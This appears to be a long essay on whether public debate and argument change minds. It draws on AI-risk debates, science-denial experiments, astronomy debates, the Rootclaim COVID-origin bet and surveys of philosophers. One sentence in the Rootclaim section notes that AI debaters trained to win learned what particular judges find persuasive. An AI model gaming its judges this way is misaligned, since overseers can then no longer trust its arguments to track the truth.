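The economist Alex Tabarrok pointed out in *Debating Economics* (2009) that a rational audience should not expect its opinion to move in a particular direction. A side that starts with 30% of the decided vote should therefore, on average, finish with 30%. In practice, the less popular side tended to gain. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, Robin Hanson, another economist, reports the results of 27 debates, in which the side that began behind almost always gained support.

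This pattern could arise even if both teams were equally persuasive. Suppose 70% of an audience supports a motion, 30% opposes it, and each side converts a tenth of the other's supporters. The majority loses 7 points and gains 3, so the vote becomes 66% to 34% and the minority wins the debate. Tabarrok doubted this explanation, because if opinion generally worked this way, people would be evenly split on whether the moon is made of cheese. He suspected that many "undecided" voters had already made up their minds. He found it odd that 30% of one audience had no opinion on whether paying for sex is wrong, and that most of them formed one that evening.

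*Winning a Debate* examined 88 debates, using records of how individuals' votes changed. In six of them, the official winner had persuaded a smaller share of both the undecided voters and the opposing side's supporters than the loser had. At a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side arguing that they are dangerous won over 44% of its opponents' supporters and lost 26% of its own to the other side. But it had started with 57% of the audience, so it lost about 15 points to the other side and gained only 11 from it, and it lost the debate. Counting the share of people each side converts instead has the opposite fault, because it tends to favour the side that was popular to begin with.

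The economist Bryan Caplan won an immigration debate under the usual rule but called the rule deeply flawed on Econlib (2020), noting that a debater who starts with no supporters cannot lose. Hanson concluded that the popular side should avoid debating if it can refuse without embarrassment.

### Two audiences on AI risk

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of three points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although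 nearly two thirds of the voters still supported it.

The voting system failed at the end of the evening and people had to vote by email, so a change in who voted could explain the three-point swing. A summary from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people switched. Many more may have switched in both directions, as at the debate about democracy.

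In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

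| How much people had heard about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Overall, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median can only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

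Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. It compares the observed split of 29 to 6 with the even split that random changes would tend to produce. This is strong evidence that estimates really rose, but it doesn't bear on whether AI is dangerous. Nobody was on stage to defend the opposite view, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the study. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously.

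People who had heard little about the subject changed their views the most, and none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. This fits the earlier evidence on experts and is what one would expect if the talk contained little that was new to them. The experts' worry fell slightly, but only two of them changed their answers, so the fall means little.

### Whether scientists should answer deniers in public

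When one side of a dispute has far better evidence, its experts may worry that debating the other side in public will make it look respectable. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch reported six online experiments on this question, with 1,773 participants in total. Participants heard or read an interview with someone who rejected scientific findings about vaccination (five experiments) or climate change (one). In some groups nobody replied, while in others an advocate for science gave the facts, exposed the speaker's rhetorical technique, or did both. For example, when the speaker demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe, the advocate could describe its safety record or point out that no medical product can meet that standard.

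Attitudes to vaccination and willingness to get vaccinated declined most when nobody replied. Giving the facts and exposing the technique each reduced the damage by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and doing both was not clearly better than doing one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired. American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines seemed to benefit most from the replies, though these comparisons were exploratory.

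But the reply usually did not undo all the harm. In five of the six experiments, people tended to end up less willing to follow the science than before, even when an advocate had answered. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise scientists to take part unless refusing would cancel the event. Hanson gives popular debaters similar advice, though his reason was the audience's vote. The experiments measured attitudes immediately after the exchange, so they cannot show how long the harm or the benefit of the reply lasted.

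Organisers can also change the format. If a programme invites one speaker from each side, viewers may conclude that scientists are evenly divided, much as jurors doubted both experts when two of them disagreed. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes how journalists can instead weight each position in proportion to the evidence for it, for instance by inviting more speakers for the better-supported side. The organiser must already know which side has the better evidence, so this approach doesn't help when that is the question. Politeness may not matter much. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports that, in tests on 3,226 Americans, hostile exchanges had trivial to small effects on how persuasive the speakers were.

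### Two debates that astronomers later settled

In April 1920 Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis debated the scale of the universe before the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. Astronomers disagreed about the size of the Milky Way and about whether spiral nebulae were clouds inside it or separate galaxies far beyond it.

| Question | Shapley | Curtis | Modern answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wide is the Milky Way? | About 300,000 light-years | About 30,000 light-years | About 100,000 light-years |
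| Where is the Sun? | Far from the centre | Near the centre | About 26,000 light-years from the centre |
| What are spiral nebulae? | Not galaxies like our own | Separate galaxies | Separate galaxies |

Shapley's case against separate galaxies depended partly on measurements by his friend Adriaan van Maanen, who compared photographs taken years apart and thought he could see the spirals turning. If the spirals were as large and distant as Curtis believed, this rotation would have required their outer parts to move faster than light. The reasoning was sound, but van Maanen's measurements were wrong. Curtis distrusted them but could not identify the error.

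Curtis argued that new stars flaring up in the spirals looked much fainter than those in the Milky Way, and so were probably much farther away. Shapley could reply that one such star, seen in the Andromeda nebula in 1885, had looked so bright that at Curtis's distances it would have to be unbelievably bright. That star was a supernova, a kind of exploding star that astronomers in 1920 had not yet distinguished from ordinary new stars, and neither man could have supplied that fact by debating better.

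Edwin Hubble settled the question of the nebulae in 1923 and 1924. In Andromeda he found a Cepheid, a star whose true brightness can be worked out from how quickly it brightens and dims. By comparing its true brightness with how bright it looked, he calculated a distance of about 900,000 light-years, well outside the Milky Way even by Shapley's large estimate of its size. Shapley had used Cepheids to make that estimate, so he could hardly reject the method. According to his colleague Cecilia Payne, he said that Hubble's letter had destroyed his universe.

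Shapley was right about the Sun's position, as studies of stellar motions showed later in the 1920s. In 1930 Robert Trumpler found that dust between the stars dims their light, an effect that had distorted both men's estimates of the Milky Way's size. A judge who declared either man the winner in 1920 would have accepted at least one large error, as Mill would have predicted for a dispute in which each side had part of the truth.

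In April 1995 astronomers marked the anniversary with another debate in Washington, this time about gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of high-energy radiation. A NASA satellite had recorded more than a thousand, spread evenly across the sky. Bohdan Paczyński argued that they came from far beyond the Milky Way, because distant galaxies are spread evenly and no known objects in our galaxy are. Donald Lamb argued that they came from neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars. If explosions had flung many of these stars out at high speed, they would form a halo around the Milky Way so large that it would look nearly even from Earth.

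Paczyński said the evidence strongly favoured great distances but did not prove them, and he named observations that could prove them. If Lamb was right, the Andromeda galaxy should have a halo of its own, and a detector about ten times as sensitive would pick up faint bursts from that direction. More precise positions would also help astronomers find the sources with ordinary telescopes.

Precise positions came first, in 1997, when the Italian-Dutch satellite BeppoSAX located several bursts quickly enough for telescopes to catch their fading light. The spectrum of a burst in May showed that its light had travelled for billions of years, so Paczyński was right. Lamb was wrong that the disputed bursts came from a halo of neutron stars around the galaxy, though he was right that many neutron stars move fast enough to escape it. Some neutron stars within the galaxy do produce bursts, but of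 a different, repeating kind.

Neither debate produced the observation that ended the dispute, but the speakers in the second identified in advance what kind of observation would. Two famous cases cannot show how often the better debater is right, especially since historians tend to remember debates whose questions later had a clear answer.

### The science court

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz wanted governments to have a standing procedure for disputes of this kind, and in 1967 he proposed an "institution for scientific judgment". In 1976 he led a presidential task force that recommended an experiment with what people had begun to call a science court. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, describes the court's purpose as helping decision-makers when experts disagree about the facts and how to interpret them.

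Each side would have a case manager, who would submit statements of scientific fact. The judges would remove any statement that contained a value judgment. The court could consider how much radiation a power station would release, but not whether to build it. A statement would count as agreed if the other side accepted it. Otherwise, the two sides would argue about it in public and question each other's evidence. The judges would then publish the agreed facts, their opinion on the disputed ones, and suggestions for research where nobody knew enough. In Kantrowitz's plan, the judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, able to follow the evidence but with no stake in the dispute.

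The best-known attempt to hold a science court was in Minnesota in the late 1970s, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered a court on the line's health effects. The farmers wanted a wider inquiry that would also consider whether anyone needed the line, and they wanted construction to stop in the meantime. The sides never agreed on terms, and the court never met. Kantrowitz later tried smaller versions of the procedure at universities, including one on space-based missile defence, but no government made the court permanent.

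The dispute in Minnesota shows one reason why. The farmers objected to losing control of their land as well as to possible health risks, so a ruling on health alone could have helped their opponents without addressing the loss of control. Critics also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate facts from values, since deciding how much evidence of harm is enough is partly a value judgment. Some feared that an official verdict would carry more authority than uncertain evidence deserved and would interfere with science and politics. A court also needs both parties to attend, and a party that benefits from doubt or delay has little reason to.

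### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

The closest thing to a science court in recent years was a private bet. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions by assigning a likelihood ratio to each piece of evidence and multiplying the ratios. Rootclaim had concluded that the COVID-19 virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted and argued that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) gives the fullest account of the debate.

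The two men advertised for judges and agreed on Will van Treuren, an entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The three sessions covered the early spread of the disease, the genetics of the virus, and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides presented for an hour and a half and then spent about three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The debaters exchanged slides ten days before each session and answered written questions two days before. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, argued Rootclaim's case in the second session.

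The bet was a large part of Miller's savings. He thought each judge had an 80% chance of agreeing with him, so if their verdicts were independent, the chance that both would side with Rootclaim was 0.2² = 4%. The real chance was probably higher, because a poor performance in the debate would affect both judges.

| Evidence | Miller's argument for a natural origin | Rootclaim's argument for a laboratory leak |
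|---|---|---|
| Early cases | The first confirmed patient sold goods at the Huanan market, which also sold wild animals, and about half of the first 40 had links to it | Doctors looked for cases linked to the market, and half of the patients had no known link |
| The city | Wuhan is a large trade centre, so an outbreak there is a modest coincidence | Wuhan has an unusually large coronavirus laboratory |
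| Furin cleavage site, a feature that helps the virus infect human airways | It has an odd form that an engineer would be unlikely to choose, and insertions of this length occur in nature | No other known virus in its group has one, and a 2018 grant proposal involving the laboratory planned to add them |
| The laboratory's viruses | Its published lists include nothing close enough to turn into the pandemic virus | Laboratories often have samples they have not yet published |
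| Two early strains | Infected animals at the market passed the virus to people twice | The virus spread and mutated elsewhere in the city before reaching the market |

Many exchanges concerned details that one side could check and correct. Rootclaim cited 92 possible cases from before the market outbreak, and Miller replied that investigators had later tested samples from those patients and found no COVID-19. He also argued that cases doubled about every three and a half days, so an outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times and produced 256 times as many infections by January as the records suggest. Rootclaim answered that the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

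### The verdict and who changed their mind

In February 2024 both judges decided in favour of a natural origin. Alexander, who watched all of the roughly fifteen hours, went from about 50% to 90% for a natural origin, so he treated the debate as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9. Another viewer who wrote about the debate went from between 65% and 80% for a laboratory leak to below 10%. A prediction market on the winner began at 70% for Rootclaim and moved toward Miller as the videos appeared. The market measured traders' expectations of the verdict, not their beliefs about the virus, and Alexander thinks hints from the participants' behaviour caused some of the later movement.

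These viewers moved much further than the forecasters who argued about AI risk, but they had chosen to watch fifteen hours of argument and write about it, and nobody surveyed a wider sample. Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a lab leak a higher probability than its old one had. If the judges were right, the case fits Mill's prediction that bystanders benefit more than partisans.

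The strength of Miller's case is hard to separate from his skill and preparation. Alexander describes him as having slides ready for almost every challenge, and Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. Wilf thought this let Miller win arguments about details while the judges lost sight of the larger picture. That is possible, since someone who has studied a UFO sighting for years may defeat every explanation a sceptic improvises and still be wrong about aliens. But Alexander found that Wilf never explained what the larger picture was, and that much of his evidence did not hold up when Miller questioned it.

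Wilf wants future debates to include written exchanges and regular reports from the judges on their thinking. Writing would reduce the advantage of a quick memory. Both sides could use the reports to address the judges' real doubts, but they would also learn what those particular judges find persuasive. That kind of learning caused trouble when researchers trained AI debaters to win.

### Whether averaging rewards exaggeration

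Wilf's main complaint was about how the judges combined the two sides' numbers. Rootclaim deliberately keeps its likelihood ratios moderate in case its own analysis is wrong. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, says that when the judges could not tell who was right on a point, they arrived at "some average of the two", which favoured whoever had given the more extreme figure.

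The arithmetic supports him. The natural average of two likelihood ratios is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Suppose Rootclaim says that a piece of evidence favours a leak by 3 to 1, and Miller says that it favours a natural origin by 100 to 1. The table shows what a judge who averaged these ratios would conclude, and how that conclusion would change if Rootclaim exaggerated.

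| Rootclaim's ratio for a leak | Miller's ratio for a natural origin | The judge's average | After ten such items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 for a natural origin | About 41 million to 1 for a natural origin |
| 30 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 for a natural origin | About 410 to 1 for a natural origin |
| 300 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 for a leak | About 240 to 1 for a leak |

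When a debater multiplies their claimed likelihood ratio by ten, this judge's odds move by a factor of about 3.2, whether or not the claim is true. A judge who averages therefore gives both sides a reason to exaggerate and puts any debater who doesn't at a disadvantage. A likelihood ratio is an opinion, so a debater can make it as large as they like, unlike the facts in Milgrom and Roberts's model, which nobody can forge.

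The judges may not have done this. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before giving any calculation, and doubted that Bayes' rule was a suitable way to reach a verdict here. Van Treuren reasoned through the evidence both informally and with numbers, and got the same answer. The estimates are also evidence against simple averaging. Alexander compared six, from the two debaters, the two judges, himself and another viewer. They spanned 23 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), with Wilf at one end and Miller at the other, so the midpoint was about 11.5 orders of magnitude from each. The four neutral estimates were all within about 7 orders of magnitude of Wilf's.

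So nobody averaged the two totals. The judges may still have averaged figures for particular items, or let a large number influence them without their noticing. Miller's most extreme figure came from a slide that multiplied about twenty improbabilities as if they were independent. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander says he later became convinced that Miller's extreme odds were "100% trolling", meant to mock the method.

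Taking each side's figures at face value can cause the same distortion even without averaging. Miller said that if the virus had leaked, there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first known outbreak would be at the market. Rootclaim gave the furin cleavage site a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a leak, although Wilf says he could have argued for a million to 1. Combining Miller's 10,000 to 1 with Rootclaim's 20 to 1 gives 500 to 1 for a natural origin. If Rootclaim had used a million to 1, the result would have been 100 to 1 for a leak. Alexander thinks the judges mostly accepted Rootclaim's low figure for the site, so its caution may have weakened its case.

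Wilf is also right that huge ratios deserve suspicion. If a prosecutor says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene, the figure leaves out the far greater chance that the laboratory mixed up its samples. But allowing for error can go too far. Someone who thinks of a hundred reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1% chance, will conclude that it has only a 37% chance of rising. No formula gives the right allowance for error, so the judge has to look at the reasons behind each number.

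The real dispute about the market was over those reasons. Miller based his figure on the share of Wuhan's people who sold goods there. Wilf replied that a busy, poorly ventilated market is a likely place for any outbreak to become visible, and that the chance of this happening at the Wuhan market was at least 1% even after a leak. He put the chance of a first outbreak there at less than 3% if the origin was natural, because earlier spillovers had mostly happened elsewhere. On his figures, the market favours a natural origin by at most about 3 to 1. Miller answered that thousands of other places in Wuhan were also crowded and stuffy, and that the virus spread through the market at its ordinary rate. The judges had to decide whose description of the market was better, and no rule for combining the two debaters' numbers could have settled that.

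### Where the question stands

Other assessments from about the same time also favoured a natural origin, but with less confidence than Alexander. A team of superforecasters gave it about a 75% chance, though the debate was one of their sources. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries, who on average gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. Critics have questioned the survey's methods, and an average can hide a wide range of views.

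The dispute continues. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not handed over the genetic sequences from early patients that the group had requested, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at the city's laboratories.

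## Whether argument brings philosophers to agree

New observations settled both of the astronomers' debates, but philosophers can seldom end a dispute that way. Although they use scientific findings where they can, they rely mostly on argument, and they have argued about some questions for more than two thousand years. Their record is the closest thing there is to a long test of what argument can do without new data.

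### Two surveys of the profession

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. In the first survey, 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments, about 47% of those invited, answered 30 questions. For the second, they invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 questions, and about 23% completed it (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). To measure change, they compared the 2009 answers with those from similar departments in 2020.

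The table shows the share who accepted or leaned toward only one answer. The rest were undecided, unfamiliar with the question, or favoured some other view.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a god? | No | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| | Yes | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, and this is compatible with earlier causes determining their choices | 59.1% | 62.8% |
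| | Yes, but it is not compatible with that | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| | No | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| | No | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| | No | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| What should ethics be based on? | Duties | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| | Consequences | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| | Virtues | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The largest shift was on a technical question about whether the standard for "knowing" something varies with context. Support for the view that it doesn't vary fell from 31.1% to 21.0%. Across 29 questions that appeared in both surveys, the most popular answer of 2009 gained support on 11 and lost it on 18. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, which lowers the share for any single one, so these losses don't show that philosophers are drifting apart. But the results show no sign of general convergence either.

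Among people who answered both surveys, most net shifts were under two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But net shifts can hide many individual changes, as they did at public debates.

Some of the change in departments came from new arrivals. For example, support for the view that people can know some things independently of experience rose in departments but fell slightly among the philosophers who answered the survey twice. Views that gained more in departments than among these individuals were often those younger philosophers favoured. This is a mild version of the pattern Planck described in physics, where new ideas prevail as a new generation replaces the old.

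### Why arguments seldom compel agreement

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, used the first survey to argue that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions of their field much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. He counts questions as big if people in the field considered them big at the start of the period over which convergence is measured, such as how the mind is related to the body. Today's big questions would be a poor test, because disagreement is part of what makes a question seem big.

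He first argues that philosophers have converged less than scientists on any answers, true or false. If scientists who converge are at least as likely as philosophers who converge to reach the truth, then philosophers have also converged less on the truth.

Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers compares two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert was setting an agenda for the coming century, while Russell was introducing readers to puzzles that were already centuries old. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) also finds no convergence on the big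 questions, although professional philosophers publish far more than they used to.

Chalmers's immediate explanation is that a philosopher can nearly always reject one of an opponent's premises without giving up much. Suppose someone argues that a good and all-powerful god would prevent pointless suffering, that pointless suffering exists, and so that no such god exists. A believer can reply that the suffering has a purpose, or that the god's power has limits. Either reply commits the believer to a new claim that critics can attack, but the believer still believes in a god. A chemist who rejected a well-replicated measurement would have to give up much more. Chalmers calls the usual result in philosophy "sophisticated disagreement".

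Arguments work better against specific claims, where a single counterexample can be enough. Janice Moulton made the same point as a complaint about the adversary method. One of Chalmers's examples of such a claim is that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people would not say she knows the time. Chalmers says philosophers have largely converged on rejecting the claim, though in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered a question about it accepted it or leaned toward it.

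It is harder to explain why philosophers have so few premises that everyone must accept. Chalmers considers several possibilities. Some questions may have no objective answer, and in some disputes people may be using a word such as "free" in different senses. Philosophical claims may be too remote from any data. Career pressures and psychological flaws could also prevent agreement, and humans may not have evolved the abilities that philosophy requires. He thinks each of these may be part of the explanation, but most of them apply to science too. Physicists also have reputations to protect, and humans did not evolve to do abstract algebra. Chalmers concludes that a full explanation would have to identify what is special about philosophical questions, and he doesn't have one.

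### Three defences of philosophy's record

Philosophers most often explain their lack of agreement by saying that solved questions leave the field. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy, so philosophers may keep only the questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. Chalmers accepts that this happens but points out that the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. The explanation also gives little support to debate as a method, since people usually resolved the questions that left by finding a new way to investigate them, such as experiment.

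Other defenders say that philosophers make progress by mapping the possible positions and working out what each one commits a person to. Chalmers agrees that this is progress, but he suspects that most philosophers are mainly after the truth. The 2020 survey only partly supports him. In it, 56% of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. On how much progress philosophy has made, 42% said a lot, 47% a little and 4% none. If a debate can succeed by clarifying the issues, as Manin thought, many philosophers believe that their debates have succeeded.

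Specialists know the arguments in their field better than other philosophers do, but they do not always agree more. The clearest case in the survey is the philosophy of religion. Among respondents who answered either that there is a god or that there is not, 78% of specialists were believers, while about 83% of other philosophers were atheists, so the specialists were no more united than their colleagues. Believers may be more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say their data cannot show whether specialising changes people's views or people's views decide what they specialise in. Chalmers also thinks the ablest philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the rest.

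### Whether expertise steadies moral judgment

Philosophers often use judgments about imaginary cases as premises. In one famous case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Most people think it is acceptable to flip the switch but wrong to push the man.

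Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) report in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Those who first read about pushing the man were more likely to judge the two actions equally bad.

The order also seemed to affect the principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why pushing is worse. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the pushing case first. When the researchers also varied the order of another pair of cases, the figures for ethicists with doctorates were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suspects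 that some philosophers chose principles to justify judgments they had already made.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training and reflection reduce the effect of the order in which people read moral cases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to think about arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. In the trolley cases, 45% of all participants gave pushing and switching the same rating when they read about pushing first, compared with 24% when they read about switching first. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect measurably reduced this effect. It was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable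 opinion.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when the same outcomes were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

In an earlier study, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, but in the later study it had no clear effect (59% against 62%). The evidence that order changes philosophers' judgments of cases is therefore much better than the evidence that it changes which principles they endorse.

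The boxcar cases may also be unusual. Bourget and Chalmers found the same order effect in their survey. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% would flip the switch if they saw that question first, but only 67% would if they saw the pushing question first. Yet when Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions, they found no order effect that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five kinds of misleading presentation. By their strict test, only one clearly affected moral philosophers and two affected laypeople, but the overall difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

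If philosophers' judgments depend on what they read a minute earlier, two of them can start from different premises for no good reason, and careful argument from those premises will not bring them to agree. A debater may also be able to sway an expert judge by choosing which example to present first, without adding a reason. But quick survey ratings differ from positions that people have defended for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the best-known writers on these cases would change their answers if the cases came in a different order. In a preliminary look at published papers, they found no strong link between the order in which a paper presented the cases and its conclusions.

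### Deep disagreement

Some philosophers think that argument must fail when people disagree about how to weigh reasons. Robert Fogelin argued this in 1985, in an essay reprinted as *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005). He begins with a couple planning a shopping trip. One wants to buy the fish last so it stays fresh, and the other wants to buy the ice cream last so it doesn't melt. They can argue about this because they both know the local roads and dislike rotten fish. Two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up because they both trust the record book.

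A deep disagreement is a clash between the background principles that people normally rely on to settle arguments. The parties may be unbiased, consistent and well informed, and still disagree. Fogelin's examples include abortion, where people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating and about the sanctity of human life, yet disagree about whether a fetus is a person. He thinks argument is impossible in such cases because it depends on common ground that the parties lack. He adds that deep disagreements may not be common.

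Critics have challenged both Fogelin's diagnosis and his conclusion. Richard Feldman replied that deep disagreements can be resolved rationally. His answer, which Henderson (2020) discusses, involves both people suspending judgment when they find that neither has the better case. This would be rational, but it wouldn't tell them whether to permit abortion. Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, holds that people can argue productively with fewer shared beliefs than Fogelin supposes. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could know that their disagreement is deep. They would presumably have to argue for some time to find out, so Fogelin's thesis gives them little reason not to start.

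In the 2020 survey, 82% of the philosophers who answered thought that abortion in the first three months was permissible, and 13% thought it was not. They were less divided than the public, which one might not expect if argument about abortion were impossible. This doesn't show that argument produced the agreement, since most philosophers are also atheists, and the answers on abortion and on God were strongly correlated. That correlation supports Fogelin's view that such opinions come as part of a larger system.

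Most philosophical opinions were much less strongly correlated. Whether people believed in a god explained only 3.5% of the variation in their other answers, and no single answer explained more. Two philosophers who disagree about free will therefore probably share many other beliefs they could use as premises. Their failure to agree looks more like Chalmers's problem, in which each side can give up a premise without losing much, than Fogelin's, in which the two sides share no premises.

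### What to believe when an equal disagrees

People who cannot persuade each other still have to decide how confident to be. The agreement theorem concerns reasoners who make no mistakes, but in a real dispute one or both people may have misjudged the evidence, and neither knows who did. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally likely to answer it correctly.

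The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Janice and Danny, who compare answers to their maths homework. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. Danny solves a new problem and then learns that Janice got a different answer. Unless one of them had some advantage this time, he should give each answer a 40% chance of being right, however sure he felt before.

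David Christensen and Adam Elga both argued in 2007 that people should generally move toward the view of a peer who disagrees with them. In the simplest version, each person gives the other's opinion the same weight as their own. Christensen adds that people need a reason independent of the dispute to judge a peer less reliable. Otherwise, someone who disagreed with a peer about a maths problem could dismiss her as bad at maths because she got that problem wrong.

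Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference can neglect the original evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben study the same construction records, which support 80% confidence that a bridge will open by June. Ben reads them correctly and arrives at 80%, but Ann misreads a table and arrives at 20%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and it makes no difference that the records support Ben's figure. Kelly thinks that Ann's opinion gives Ben some reason for doubt, but that the records still count, so both should end up above 50%.

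Kelly's rule gives the better answer in this example, but Ann and Ben may be unable to follow it. Ann does not know that she misread the table, so she will think the records support her. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* notes that people who hold firm against their peers risk dogmatism. Splitting the difference would reduce Ann's error, but it would also move Ben away from the right answer.

If two people both began with bad reasoning, however, moving toward each other's views cannot make their beliefs reasonable. The encyclopedia describes a man who hears a bump at night and decides there is an intruder, although he has five pets and an old, noisy house. He finds nobody upstairs and concludes the intruder is downstairs. He has responded sensibly to what he found, but his belief is still unreasonable. In the same way, moving toward a peer's view can be the right response to disagreement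 and still leave both people far from what the evidence supports.

Equal weight is also hard to apply in philosophy, because nobody has a list of correct answers to use in judging who is a peer. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about how popular various views were among their colleagues. In the 2020 survey, 70% thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they can, a peer's disagreement is weaker evidence that anyone has made a mistake.

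### After winning or losing a debate

On the equal-weight view, debaters should make much of the adjustment in their confidence before a debate begins, because knowing that an equally able opponent has studied the same evidence is already a reason to be less confident. The debate then adds new arguments, a chance to see how well each side answers them, and perhaps a verdict.

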